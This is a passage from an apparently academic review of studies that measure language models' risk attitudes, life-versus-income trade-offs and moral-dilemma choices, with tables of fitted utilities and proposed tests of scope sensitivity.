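In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT-5.4 to choose between two life stories, each several paragraphs long. The question was "Which life would you prefer for yourself?", so the answers concern the length and quality of one's own life, not the number of other people saved.

They built over 21,000 different pairs from 28 basic stories. In each story, they randomly varied the age at death between 60 and 90, and the household income between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation. They also varied the year of birth and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 saw the same pairs in separate prompts and answered either with a single letter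 or after reasoning. The researchers had not yet published the human results, so the model couldn't have learned them from its training text.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how strongly the choices responded to differences in the logarithm of income and the logarithm of longevity. Dividing the response to longevity by the response to income gives the value of a longer life in terms of income. As in the exchange-rate formula, this is a ratio of slopes, so the overall level of noise cancels out. The table compares GPT-5.4's responses with those of the human participants, which are set to 1. The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them.

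| Measure | People | GPT-5.4, single letter | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to longevity | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of longevity in terms of income | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Value of hardship at work in terms of income | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

If people would accept a 10 per cent lower income for a 5 per cent longer life, GPT-5.4's single-letter answers would imply giving up about 14 per cent for the same gain, and its reasoned answers about 21 per cent. The differences between the single-letter answers and people's on longevity and hardship could be due to chance, but the difference on longevity after reasoning is too large to be due to chance.

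The first three rows partly reflect the model's greater consistency. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same story 74 per cent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.4's single-letter answers. After a rough correction for this difference, the model responds to income about as strongly as people do, and to longevity about 40 per cent more strongly.

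GPT-5.4 was also better than another person at predicting what a given participant would choose. Its choices correlated with people's at 0.33 when it answered with a single letter and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. Some of this advantage again comes from consistency, but Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preferred story in 86 per cent of pairs with a single letter and 92 per cent after reasoning. The model was instructed to act as a person, so its choices are better evidence of how well it predicts human preferences than of what it values itself.

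The logarithms in this study are an assumption, as they are in the exchange rates between groups. Within any one story, the highest possible income was only twice the lowest, and the longest possible life was one and a half times the shortest. A logarithm is close to a straight line over ranges this narrow, so the data are weak evidence on whether the value of income or longevity would level off at larger amounts.

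Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions of which story people would choose but moved its trade-offs further from people's own. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning focuses the model on a story's most prominent features, which often determine the choice. Weighing a few more years of life against a somewhat higher income may depend more on intuition.

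## Choices between gambles

The curves fitted to forced choices depend on an assumption about a model's errors. Gambles give a more direct measure of curvature, because the researcher sets the probabilities and looks for the odds at which the model is indifferent. If the model answered more randomly, its choices on either side of that point would be closer to an even split, but the point would not move. The point still depends on the model's attitude to risk as well as on its value function, so a risk-averse model that values outcomes in proportion to their size can look like one whose value function flattens.

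### The expected-utility test

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they had fitted also predict how models value lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from forced choices, as they had for ordinary outcomes. They then measured how far this utility was from the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's possible outcomes. Under expected utility theory, the two should be equal.

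The average error fell as models became more capable, and its correlation with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.87. In another version, where models had to infer the odds, the correlation was −0.68. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average utility of wins by individual candidates. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models do more than plug stated odds into a formula. However, noise may explain part of both trends. Weaker models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities are less precise and would produce larger errors even if the models treated lotteries correctly.

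In principle, this test could show whether a logarithmic curve reflects a model's values or only its errors. Suppose the fitted utility of N QALYs (years in full health) is log10 N, but the model actually values every year equally. It would value an even chance of 1 or 10 QALYs the same as a certain 5.5 QALYs, so the lottery's fitted utility would be higher than the average of the two outcomes' utilities.

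| Even chance of | Average of the two fitted utilities | Utility of the lottery if every year counts equally | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 QALYs | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 1 or 10 QALYs | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 or 10 QALYs | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Only lotteries whose quantities are far apart would clearly expose the wrong curve. The error axis of the published chart runs from 1.0 down to 0.3, so even the best models' average errors may be as large as the gap in the middle row. Mazeika and colleagues do not list their lotteries or report separate errors for different amounts of one good. Some of the lotteries, such as the election, involve no quantity. The results therefore support the claim that larger models treat lotteries more coherently, but they do not establish the shape of the curve.

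### From consistency to curvature

Earlier research tested whether models' choices were consistent. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues found that GPT's budget decisions were largely consistent with maximising some utility function. Such consistency reveals only how GPT ranks the options, so it does not determine the shape of the utility curve.

In 2024, Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo (*LLM Economicus?*) and a separate group led by Jingru Jia fitted formulas from economics to models' choices. Jia's group used prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Its formula has an exponent applied to the size of gains and losses, a multiplier that makes losses count for more or less than gains, and a parameter that distorts probabilities, so that a 5 per cent chance might count as 10 per cent. The usual version requires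 a positive exponent, so fitting it can't show that a model's value function is bounded.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, considered a much wider range of formulas. One is constant absolute risk aversion, usually written 1 − e^(−ax), which does have a limit. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to check that a formula predicts a model's choices before drawing conclusions from the formula's curve. According to Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, economic formulas such as prospect theory have so far explained little of models' behaviour.

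### Why near-perfect choices reveal little curvature

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices based on three pairs of gambles, each appearing once as gains and once as losses. The table's last column gives the exponents with which a person who doesn't distort probabilities would pick the option with the better expected payoff.

| Option A | Option B | Better expected gain | Exponents that lead to this choice |
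|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A | above 0.73 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A | above 0.63 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B | below 1.24 |

The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers trained to reason before answering, nearly always maximised the expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons between open models from the same family suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

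Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The table shows the exponents they fitted in both conditions.

| Chooser | Exponent with stated odds | Exponent with past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.86 | 0.83 |
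| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 1.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The gambles can't establish that sensitivity diminishes, though the exponents with stated odds suggest that it does so mildly. Any exponent between 0.73 and 1.24 favours the gamble with the better expected payoff in all three pairs, so a model that always maximises expected payoff could be assigned 0.87 or 1.2. Allowing for distorted probabilities widens the range further. The choices of two small reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, had a correlation of at least 0.98, yet the fitted exponent was 0.85 for Qwen, which would mean each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, and 1.33 for Olmo, which would mean it is worth more.

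The pair with $5,000 rules out some strongly curved value functions. Someone who valued $N at 1 + log10 N, and getting nothing at zero, would take the certain $3,500. So would someone who valued it at N/(N + 1000). But someone with a bounded value function would take the gamble if the function levelled off at larger amounts. With N/(N + k), any k above $7,000 is enough.

### Is the model solving an exercise?

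A prompt with two labelled options and stated percentages looks like a textbook problem. A model trained on mathematics may calculate the expected payoff because that is how such problems are usually solved. This may also explain why the choices over small sums in Marks and Vollberg mostly followed expected value.

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by switching off reasoning in open models and telling GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason without calculating expected values. Each model answered 35 lottery questions 256 times. The questions came from an established experiment with people, and the last row shows that experiment's results.

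| Chooser | Exponent | Weight of losses relative to gains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are missing from the table because prospect theory predicted their choices too poorly. The models' exponents are all lower than people's, so the models' value functions are more strongly curved, although Wang and colleagues describe the models as slightly less risk-averse than people.

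Gemini 2.5 Flash has an exponent of 0.50 here, compared with 0.93 in the experiment by Ge and colleagues. The ban on calculation may explain some of the difference, but the gambles and the fitting methods also differed. The formula used by Wang and colleagues has no separate parameter for how randomly a model answers. With an exponent of 1, it predicts that a model will almost never pick an option whose expected payoff is 10 units lower. A model that valued money proportionally but often made such mistakes would therefore get an exponent below 1.

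In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another with 12 and 20 per cent. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out calculations. All twelve were risk averse, to different degrees. For open models, Buchanan and Foster measured the strength of each preference from the scores that determine the probability of each letter. The models ranked investments fairly consistently, but adding a third option that was plainly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This is also a problem for utilities fitted to forced choices, because those utilities depend on the strength of preferences.

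Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* that two models chose more cautiously than the people they were meant to imitate. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, came closer to the human answers.

Changing the wording is another way to deal with the problem. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models decisions in worded scenarios, then purely mathematical versions of the same decisions. Payne suggests that models absorb human attitudes to risk from language, so a scenario's description can change how much risk they accept.

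None of these conditions isolates a single true value function. If a model calculates expected payoffs whenever it makes real decisions, it will act as if it values outcomes in proportion to their size, regardless of how it answers when it can't calculate. But it might calculate only when a prompt looks like an exercise.

### What a million dollars means to a chatbot

Choices that involve money are also hard to interpret. *Utility Engineering* includes the outcome "You receive $500,000", but a chatbot has no bank account and buys nothing. It could answer as a typical person would, as if a user were receiving the money, or as if the sum were a score.

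These interpretations can imply very different attitudes to risk, even with the same utility function. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, someone who owns $10,000 would give up an even chance of winning $1 million for a guaranteed payment of about $90,000. Someone who owns $10 million would need about $488,000, which is close to the expected payoff of $500,000. A model whose answer is $488,000 might therefore value money proportionally, or logarithmically with a large assumed wealth.

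Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't specify the current state of the world, so each model supplies its own assumptions. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to news of a cure. The researchers report little distortion from this in practice, but gambles over money are especially sensitive to assumed wealth.

Buchanan and Foster's prompts also don't state the investor's wealth or the amount invested. They refer to "your annual financial portfolio" and give returns in percentages, so the answers can't show whether a model would be more cautious with $1 billion than with $1,000. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched those levels closely. A developer could therefore change the attitude to risk that a study measures.

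A researcher could reduce the ambiguity by stating who receives the money and how much they already have. Gambles over lives avoid most of this ambiguity because the people rescued benefit whether or not the model has any use for money.

### The disease problem

The best-known gamble over lives comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). Participants read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent of participants. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent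 of this group chose the first programme.

No single value function for lives saved explains both results, so a researcher testing a model on the problem needs to use both wordings. In Ge and colleagues' money gambles, switching between gains and losses changed the conversational models' choices much more than the reasoning models'.

The original numbers also reveal little about curvature. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who values lives saved proportionally is indifferent between them, and every value function with diminishing sensitivity favours the certain rescue. Raising the 600 while keeping the odds and the 200 certain lives fixed would reveal more. If saving nobody has a value of zero, someone who values saving N lives at N^0.3 would prefer the gamble only if it could save more than about 7,800 people. The threshold would be 1,000 people for N/(N + 1000) and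 800 million for 1 + log10 N.

This problem also appears many times in models' training data, because it is discussed throughout psychology and economics. A model may therefore repeat the usual answer, or the usual warning about framing. Ge and colleagues wrote new decision problems for this reason, as did Payne.

### A test that could separate a logarithm from a limit

None of the studies described here reports choices between gambles over lives as the stakes rise by several orders of magnitude. Ge and colleagues used payoffs from $4 to $5,000, but the odds changed along with the amounts, so their results can't distinguish a logarithmic valuer from a bounded one. The earlier test, with a guaranteed rescue and a 50–50 gamble, was designed to make that distinction.

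That test can require prizes larger than the world's population. A variant avoids this by fixing the prize at ten times the number of people the certain option saves and varying the chance of success. If the gamble fails, it saves one person. The table shows the chance of success at which each valuer would be indifferent between the gamble and the certain option.

| Saved for certain | Saved if the gamble succeeds | N | N^0.3 | 1 + log10 N | N/(N + 1000) |
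|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 33% | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 47% | 75% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 10% | 49% | 83% | 99% |
| 10 million | 100 million | 10% | 50% | 88% | 99.99% |

The change from row to row matters more than any single percentage. A model that distorts probabilities would produce different percentages, but if the distortion were the same at every scale, it could not make a proportional valuer require 10 per cent in one row and near certainty in another. The logarithmic valuer slowly becomes more cautious, while the bounded valuer starts out almost proportional and ends up refusing nearly any risk. If the bounded valuer's halfway point were 10 million lives instead of 1,000, it would look proportional in the first three rows and require 55 per cent in the last.

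A prompt might describe two rescue plans, one that would certainly save 1,000 people and one with a 75 per cent chance of saving 10,000 and a 25 per cent chance of saving one. The prompt should say that everyone not rescued will die. The number of people in danger should be the same in every row, because a model could otherwise respond to the proportion saved, as people did when judging aid to refugee camps. Testing 15 probabilities per row, with 20 answers for each order of the options, would take 2,400 prompts. Several of the probabilities would have to be above 95 per cent, where the two curves differ most at large stakes.

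A model might also refuse to gamble with 10 million lives because it follows a rule against risking a certain rescue. To test this, the researcher could halve the chance of success in both plans, so that neither is certain. Under expected utility theory, this should not change which plan a model prefers. A model that was only avoiding the loss of a certain rescue might switch to the plan that could save more people.

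Finally, a model that answers by calculating the expected number of lives saved will be indifferent at about 10 per cent in every row. To check whether the format prompted the calculation, the researcher could repeat the test with the odds given only through records of past rescues, or with a decision that comes up partway through a longer task.

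## The number of lives in moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas involve weighing the number of lives saved against factors such as who the people are or what someone must do to save them, rather than against the chance of saving them, as in a gamble. Several studies have given language models large sets of dilemmas in which the number of lives varies, but the groups rarely contain more than five people.

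### Self-driving cars

Many of these dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website where people decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each scenario has two groups of one to five characters, and the car must kill one group. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published results based on about 40 million decisions. People tended to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

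In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned the scenarios into text and generated 50,000 at random. In one, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers. Takemoto asked each model which was better for autonomous driving, "Case 1" or "Case 2". The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (on 10,000 scenarios), Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

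The scenarios varied nine features, including the size of the groups, the characters' ages and whether the car had to swerve. For each feature, Takemoto estimated how much it changed the chance that the model would spare a group. If a model spared the larger group 80 per cent of the time and the smaller group 20 per cent, the effect of group size would be 60 percentage points.

Sparing more people was the strongest preference of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It was GPT-4's second strongest, after sparing humans over pets. GPT-4 also favoured larger groups more strongly than people do, which Takemoto suggests is a sign that models make more uncompromising decisions. But the larger effect, like a steeper utility curve, may only mean that GPT-4 chooses more consistently.

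PaLM 2 slightly favoured sparing smaller groups. But when Takemoto asked it to explain these choices, it often wrote that they would result in fewer deaths. It had apparently misread the scenario or confused the people who would die with those who would live, so its choices are poor evidence of what it values.

Takemoto's main measure shows only whether a model tends to favour the larger group. The Moral Machine method can also estimate a separate effect for each additional character, but the larger group never has more than four extra characters. Using much larger groups would not help if the choice were only between saving more people and saving fewer. The table shows how often three imaginary valuers would choose the larger group, using the Thurstonian formula with a spread of 1 for every outcome. Each value function is scaled so that the valuer picks two people over one 76 per cent of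 the time.

| Value function | 2 people over 1 | 5 people over 1 | 100 people over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: N | 76% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| Logarithmic: log2 N | 76% | 95% | almost 100% |
| Bounded: 6N/(N + 1) | 76% | 92% | 98% |

When the choice is between 100 lives and one, all three valuers choose the larger group nearly every time. Dilemmas in which the number of lives conflicts with another feature would reveal more. For example, a model that would spare one doctor over two criminals might switch at five criminals, or at 50. The Moral Machine's scenarios include such conflicts, but they have at most five characters on each side, so they can't reveal a switching point of 50.

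### What happens when the labels change

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. They then found a flaw in how his program generated the scenarios. In scenarios that tested the effect of group size, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 75 per cent of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to prefer saving more people, and one that always answered "Case 2" to prefer saving fewer.

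With the original wording, Llama 2 chose Case 1 only 53 per cent of the time, so a constant bias of that size towards Case 1 would have had little effect. Changing the labels had a much larger effect. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed, although the scenarios were the same.

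They next generated a balanced set of scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open models. The versions differed only in details such as the labels, the order of the options or the punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6 per cent of scenarios, and the three smaller models did so in under 1.3 per cent.

The two options in these scenarios usually differed in several ways at once, so a model might have been inconsistent about age or social status but consistent about numbers. Oh and Demberg tested this with about 1,000 scenarios in which the options differed only in the number of characters. They gave a model three versions of each prompt (the original, a reworded version, and the same rewording with A and B as labels) and counted how often the three answers were not all the same. With random answers, this would happen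 75 per cent of the time.

| Model | Disagreement, average over all rewordings | Disagreement when the two options swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 65% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that Mistral 7B has a fairly consistent preference for saving more lives. But its choice changed in 65 per cent of scenarios when the options swapped places, which suggests it often chose by position. Llama 3.1 70B was more robust, and its most consistent preferences were for saving more lives and for sparing humans over pets.

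The models did well when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, which suggests that they could follow the instructions. Oh and Demberg argue that the models lack the ability to weigh conflicting moral considerations, and that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements are therefore unsound. This is convincing for the small models, but Oh and Demberg did not test the effect of rewording on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which relied less on particular labels and still showed clear preferences in the balanced scenarios.

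### The reasons models give

A model may save the larger group because it counts lives or for an unrelated reason. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examined the explanations 85 models gave for their choices in 640 self-driving-car dilemmas. Consequentialist reasons appeal to an action's results, such as the number of lives saved, while deontological reasons appeal to duties or rules, such as treating everyone equally. Another language model sorted the explanations into 16 types, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

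In half the dilemmas the groups were the same size, and in the other half one person was weighed against two or five. Models gave more consequentialist reasons when the sizes differed, often that one option saved more lives, and more deontological reasons when the sizes were equal. Both tendencies were stronger in models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One would expect this if models compared the number of lives first and used other reasons when the numbers were equal.

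Samway and colleagues also measured how often each model saved the larger group, a score they call utility. The average was 64 per cent when models had to decide before explaining and 79 per cent when they reasoned first. Models trained to reason at length scored higher still. The table compares some of them with similar models that lack this training but also wrote out their reasoning first.

| Standard model | Saves the larger group | Reasoning model | Saves the larger group |
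|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | R1 Llama 8B | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | R1 Llama 70B | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77% | QwQ 32B | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | DeepSeek R1 | 96% |

In Raiyan's donation experiments, by contrast, asking for step-by-step reasoning made models favour a named child over statistics about millions even more strongly. The car dilemmas put both numbers side by side, which makes it much easier for a model to focus on comparing them when it reasons.

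A score below 100 per cent can reflect the order of the options rather than low sensitivity to numbers. For example, a model that always answers "A" saves the larger group exactly half the time, because the larger group appears equally often in each position. Models whose answers changed with the order of the options tended to have lower scores. In a test of nine models with three new wordings, rewording the dilemmas affected the scores much less than changing the model did.

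The score also combines choices between one person and two with choices between one and five. If half the dilemmas were of each kind, a score of 79 per cent could come from a model that ignores the size of the larger group and saves it 79 per cent of the time in both kinds. It could also come from a model that responds strongly to size, saving two people 58 per cent of the time and five people every time. Samway and colleagues could distinguish these models by reporting a separate score for each kind of dilemma, though this would still not test groups larger than five.

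### When saving more people requires harm

The car in these dilemmas kills someone whatever the model chooses, so a rule against killing gives little guidance. Such a rule matters more when one can avoid directly harming anyone by doing nothing. In the classic example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for their organs.

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) tested models' attitudes to such cases with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire developed for people. Five of its nine statements concern impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's wellbeing counts equally and that we should make large sacrifices to help strangers. One is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four concern instrumental harm, or harming some people to help a larger number. One is that torturing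 an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

Fifteen models reasoned about each statement and then rated their agreement with it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Marraffini and colleagues averaged the ratings over ten runs of each of six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the scale. The table shows some of the results alongside those of 282 people from an earlier study.

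| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Ten of the fifteen models endorsed impartial beneficence more than people did, and nine accepted instrumental harm less. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination "artificial moral criteria" because it matches neither the views of ordinary people nor those of philosophers who hold any of the main moral theories. The pattern is much clearer for harm than for beneficence. Larger models tended to be closer to people on beneficence, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus endorsed it less than people did. Nine of the models also rated 90 new statements, with similar results.

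Neither part of the questionnaire measures scope sensitivity. Someone can hold that everyone counts equally and still value each additional life less than the one before, as long as it doesn't matter whose life comes first. The statements on harm refer to "several" people, "hundreds" or "more", but they also describe different acts. A researcher could test scope sensitivity by keeping the statement about torture and changing the number of people the bomb would kill from ten to ten million.

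### Adding consequences

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) came closer to such a test by adding consequences to dilemmas while keeping the available actions the same. In one dilemma, a criminal gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One altered version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Others describe the hostages' screams or replace the hostages with "your family".

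The study tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas, 269 of which had a version with added consequences. Each model answered each version 60 times, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the models usually followed the moral rule. Each of the three kinds of alteration made nearly every model more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, added consequences had the largest effect.

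The models most reluctant to break rules shifted about as much as the others, so their reluctance did not make them indifferent to consequences. But if a model breaks the rule in only 20 per cent of its answers, a shift of 10 points still leaves it following the rule in most of them. These figures are averages over many dilemmas, which can hide complete reversals in a few.

In a small survey, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas with the same kinds of alteration. Added consequences raised their support for breaking the rule by 8 points, compared with 12 for a personal relationship and 11 for emotional detail. Most models instead responded most to added consequences. Sauter and Schirmer could also strengthen or remove this response in Llama 3.1 8B by changing its internal activity as it processed a dilemma, so a model's sensitivity to consequences need not be fixed.

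The researchers intended the alteration to emphasise the benefits of breaking the rule without changing the facts, and they kept the number of people in each dilemma the same. The hostage example arguably changes the facts, because the original doesn't mention further crimes. Either way, the result shows that mentioning benefits affects a model's answer, but not whether 1,000 hostages would affect it more than ten would.

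### A rule against the act, or a flat valuation?

None of the studies described here raises the number saved step by step while keeping the harm the same. Suppose one did, and a model refused to kill one person whether that would save ten people or a million. The model might value every life equally and follow a rule against killing, so its refusals would not show that it places almost the same value on ten lives as on a million.

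Let the penalty p be the extra weight a model gives to not being the one who kills. Killing one person to save N gives an outcome worth v(N), while refusing gives an outcome worth v(1), because the one person survives. The model kills only if v(N) is greater than v(1) + p. An absolute rule against killing corresponds to an infinite p. If p is finite, the model breaks the rule when enough is at stake, a position philosophers call threshold deontology.

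The table shows the smallest penalty, in multiples of the value of one life, that would make a valuer refuse to kill one person to save a million. The last row uses the magnitude exponent from the bird study.

| v(N) | Smallest penalty that leads to refusal |
|---|---|
| N | 999,999 |
| N/(N + 1000) | 999 |
| N^0.3 | 62 |
| 1 + log10 N | 6 |
| N^0.02 | 0.3 |

If a valuer cares about lives in proportion to their number but refuses to kill to save a million people, it must object to killing very strongly. If the value of saving N people instead grows as N^0.02, saving a million is worth only 1.3 times as much as saving one, so a mild dislike of killing is enough for the valuer to refuse. Both valuers refuse at every number up to a million, so we can't tell them apart by their refusals alone.

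The result is similarly ambiguous when a model does switch at some number. If it starts to kill when the act would save just over 1,000 people, it could be valuing lives in proportion to their number, with a penalty for killing of about 1,000 lives, or by the base-10 logarithm of their number, with a penalty of 3.

One solution is to test the same model on the rescue gambles described earlier, which involve no killing. Given a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a gamble on saving 10,000, a model that values lives in proportion to their number needs only a 10 per cent chance of success, whatever rule it follows about killing. A model that values N lives at N^0.02 needs about 95 per cent. If a model refuses to kill however many lives that would save, but accepts the gamble at 10 per cent, its refusal comes from a rule against killing rather than from valuing lives flatly.

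Another solution is to include the same harmful act in both options. The model would have to kill one person either way, and would choose between the certain rescue and the gamble. The penalty for killing then cancels out, so the choice depends only on the value of the lives saved. A model with an absolute rule against killing may refuse to answer, which would be evidence of the rule.

The researcher could also vary the harmful act, from killing someone to breaking their arm to stealing a car. A model that values lives in proportion to their number, and gives each act a finite penalty, will accept worse acts as the number saved rises. If a model's valuation barely rises with the number of lives, its decision will depend mostly on the act and very little on the number. The researcher could also ask which outcome is better without asking the model to bring it about, since a model can consistently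 judge that it would be far better if a million people survived and that killing someone to save them is wrong.

In all these tests, the researcher needs to record refusals to choose. Takemoto excluded answers that didn't clearly pick a case, and left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it gave almost no valid answers. Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times, until they got a valid choice. Many of the failures they saw were only formatting mistakes. But in a dilemma about killing one person to save others, a model may answer "I cannot choose" because it follows a rule against the act, and discarding such answers could make it look more willing to trade lives than it is.

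Existing scenarios could provide a first, limited test. In some Moral Machine dilemmas, the car has to swerve to save the larger group, and in others it only has to continue straight. A model with a rule against actively causing harm should favour the larger group less when the car must swerve. Takemoto's original scenarios can't test this cleanly because the case where the car swerves always has the same label, but Oh and Demberg's balanced scenarios could.

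## Whether stated valuations are stable and guide behaviour

If all of a model's answers come from one valuation, a curve measured with one kind of prompt should predict its answers to other prompts, and perhaps its behaviour in tasks that don't mention values. Some of the earlier evidence suggests that valuations depend on the prompt. Two models gave large and small sums of money almost the same rating when they rated each sum separately, but gave ratings almost proportional to the amounts when the sums appeared in a list. GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in different countries shrank when the prompt stated who would die.

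The countries kept their order, however. A ranking can therefore be stable while the magnitudes behind it, which determine scope sensitivity, are not.

### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after changing the prompt in ways that should not matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue. They also placed the questions after long coding tasks from SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. They report high correlations between the original and new utilities for every change, but show them only as heatmaps. GPT-4o mini's utilities for seven outcomes also changed little as the prompt included more of a coding task.

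This is good evidence that the ranking of very different outcomes does not depend on a particular wording. It is much weaker evidence about scope sensitivity, because Pearson's correlation depends mostly on the largest gaps between outcomes and is 1 whenever one set of utilities is a stretched or shifted copy of the other. The table shows two hypothetical sets of utilities for the same eight outcomes.

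| Outcome | Utility with wording 1 | Utility with wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Recession | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Minor flood | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Receive $10 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Receive a car | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Save 10 lives | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Save 100 lives | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Save 1,000 lives | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The two columns have the same ranking and a correlation above 0.998. But saving ten times as many lives adds 0.3 with the first wording and only 0.1 with the second. A flatter curve makes exchange rates larger, so a gap of 0.3 between two groups would mean a rate of 10 to 1 with the first wording and 1,000 to 1 with the second. Mazeika and colleagues do not report a comparison of the fitted curves' slopes, which is needed to tell whether scope sensitivity changes with the wording.

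### Changing the task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, from June 2026, varied the task the model was doing when it chose between two outcomes. Four prompts told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and asked it to reason within that task before choosing. A fifth, neutral prompt asked only for the comparison. Five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times with each prompt. The outcomes included one death averted in each of seven world regions, gains and debts from $1 to $100 million, and a nuclear war.

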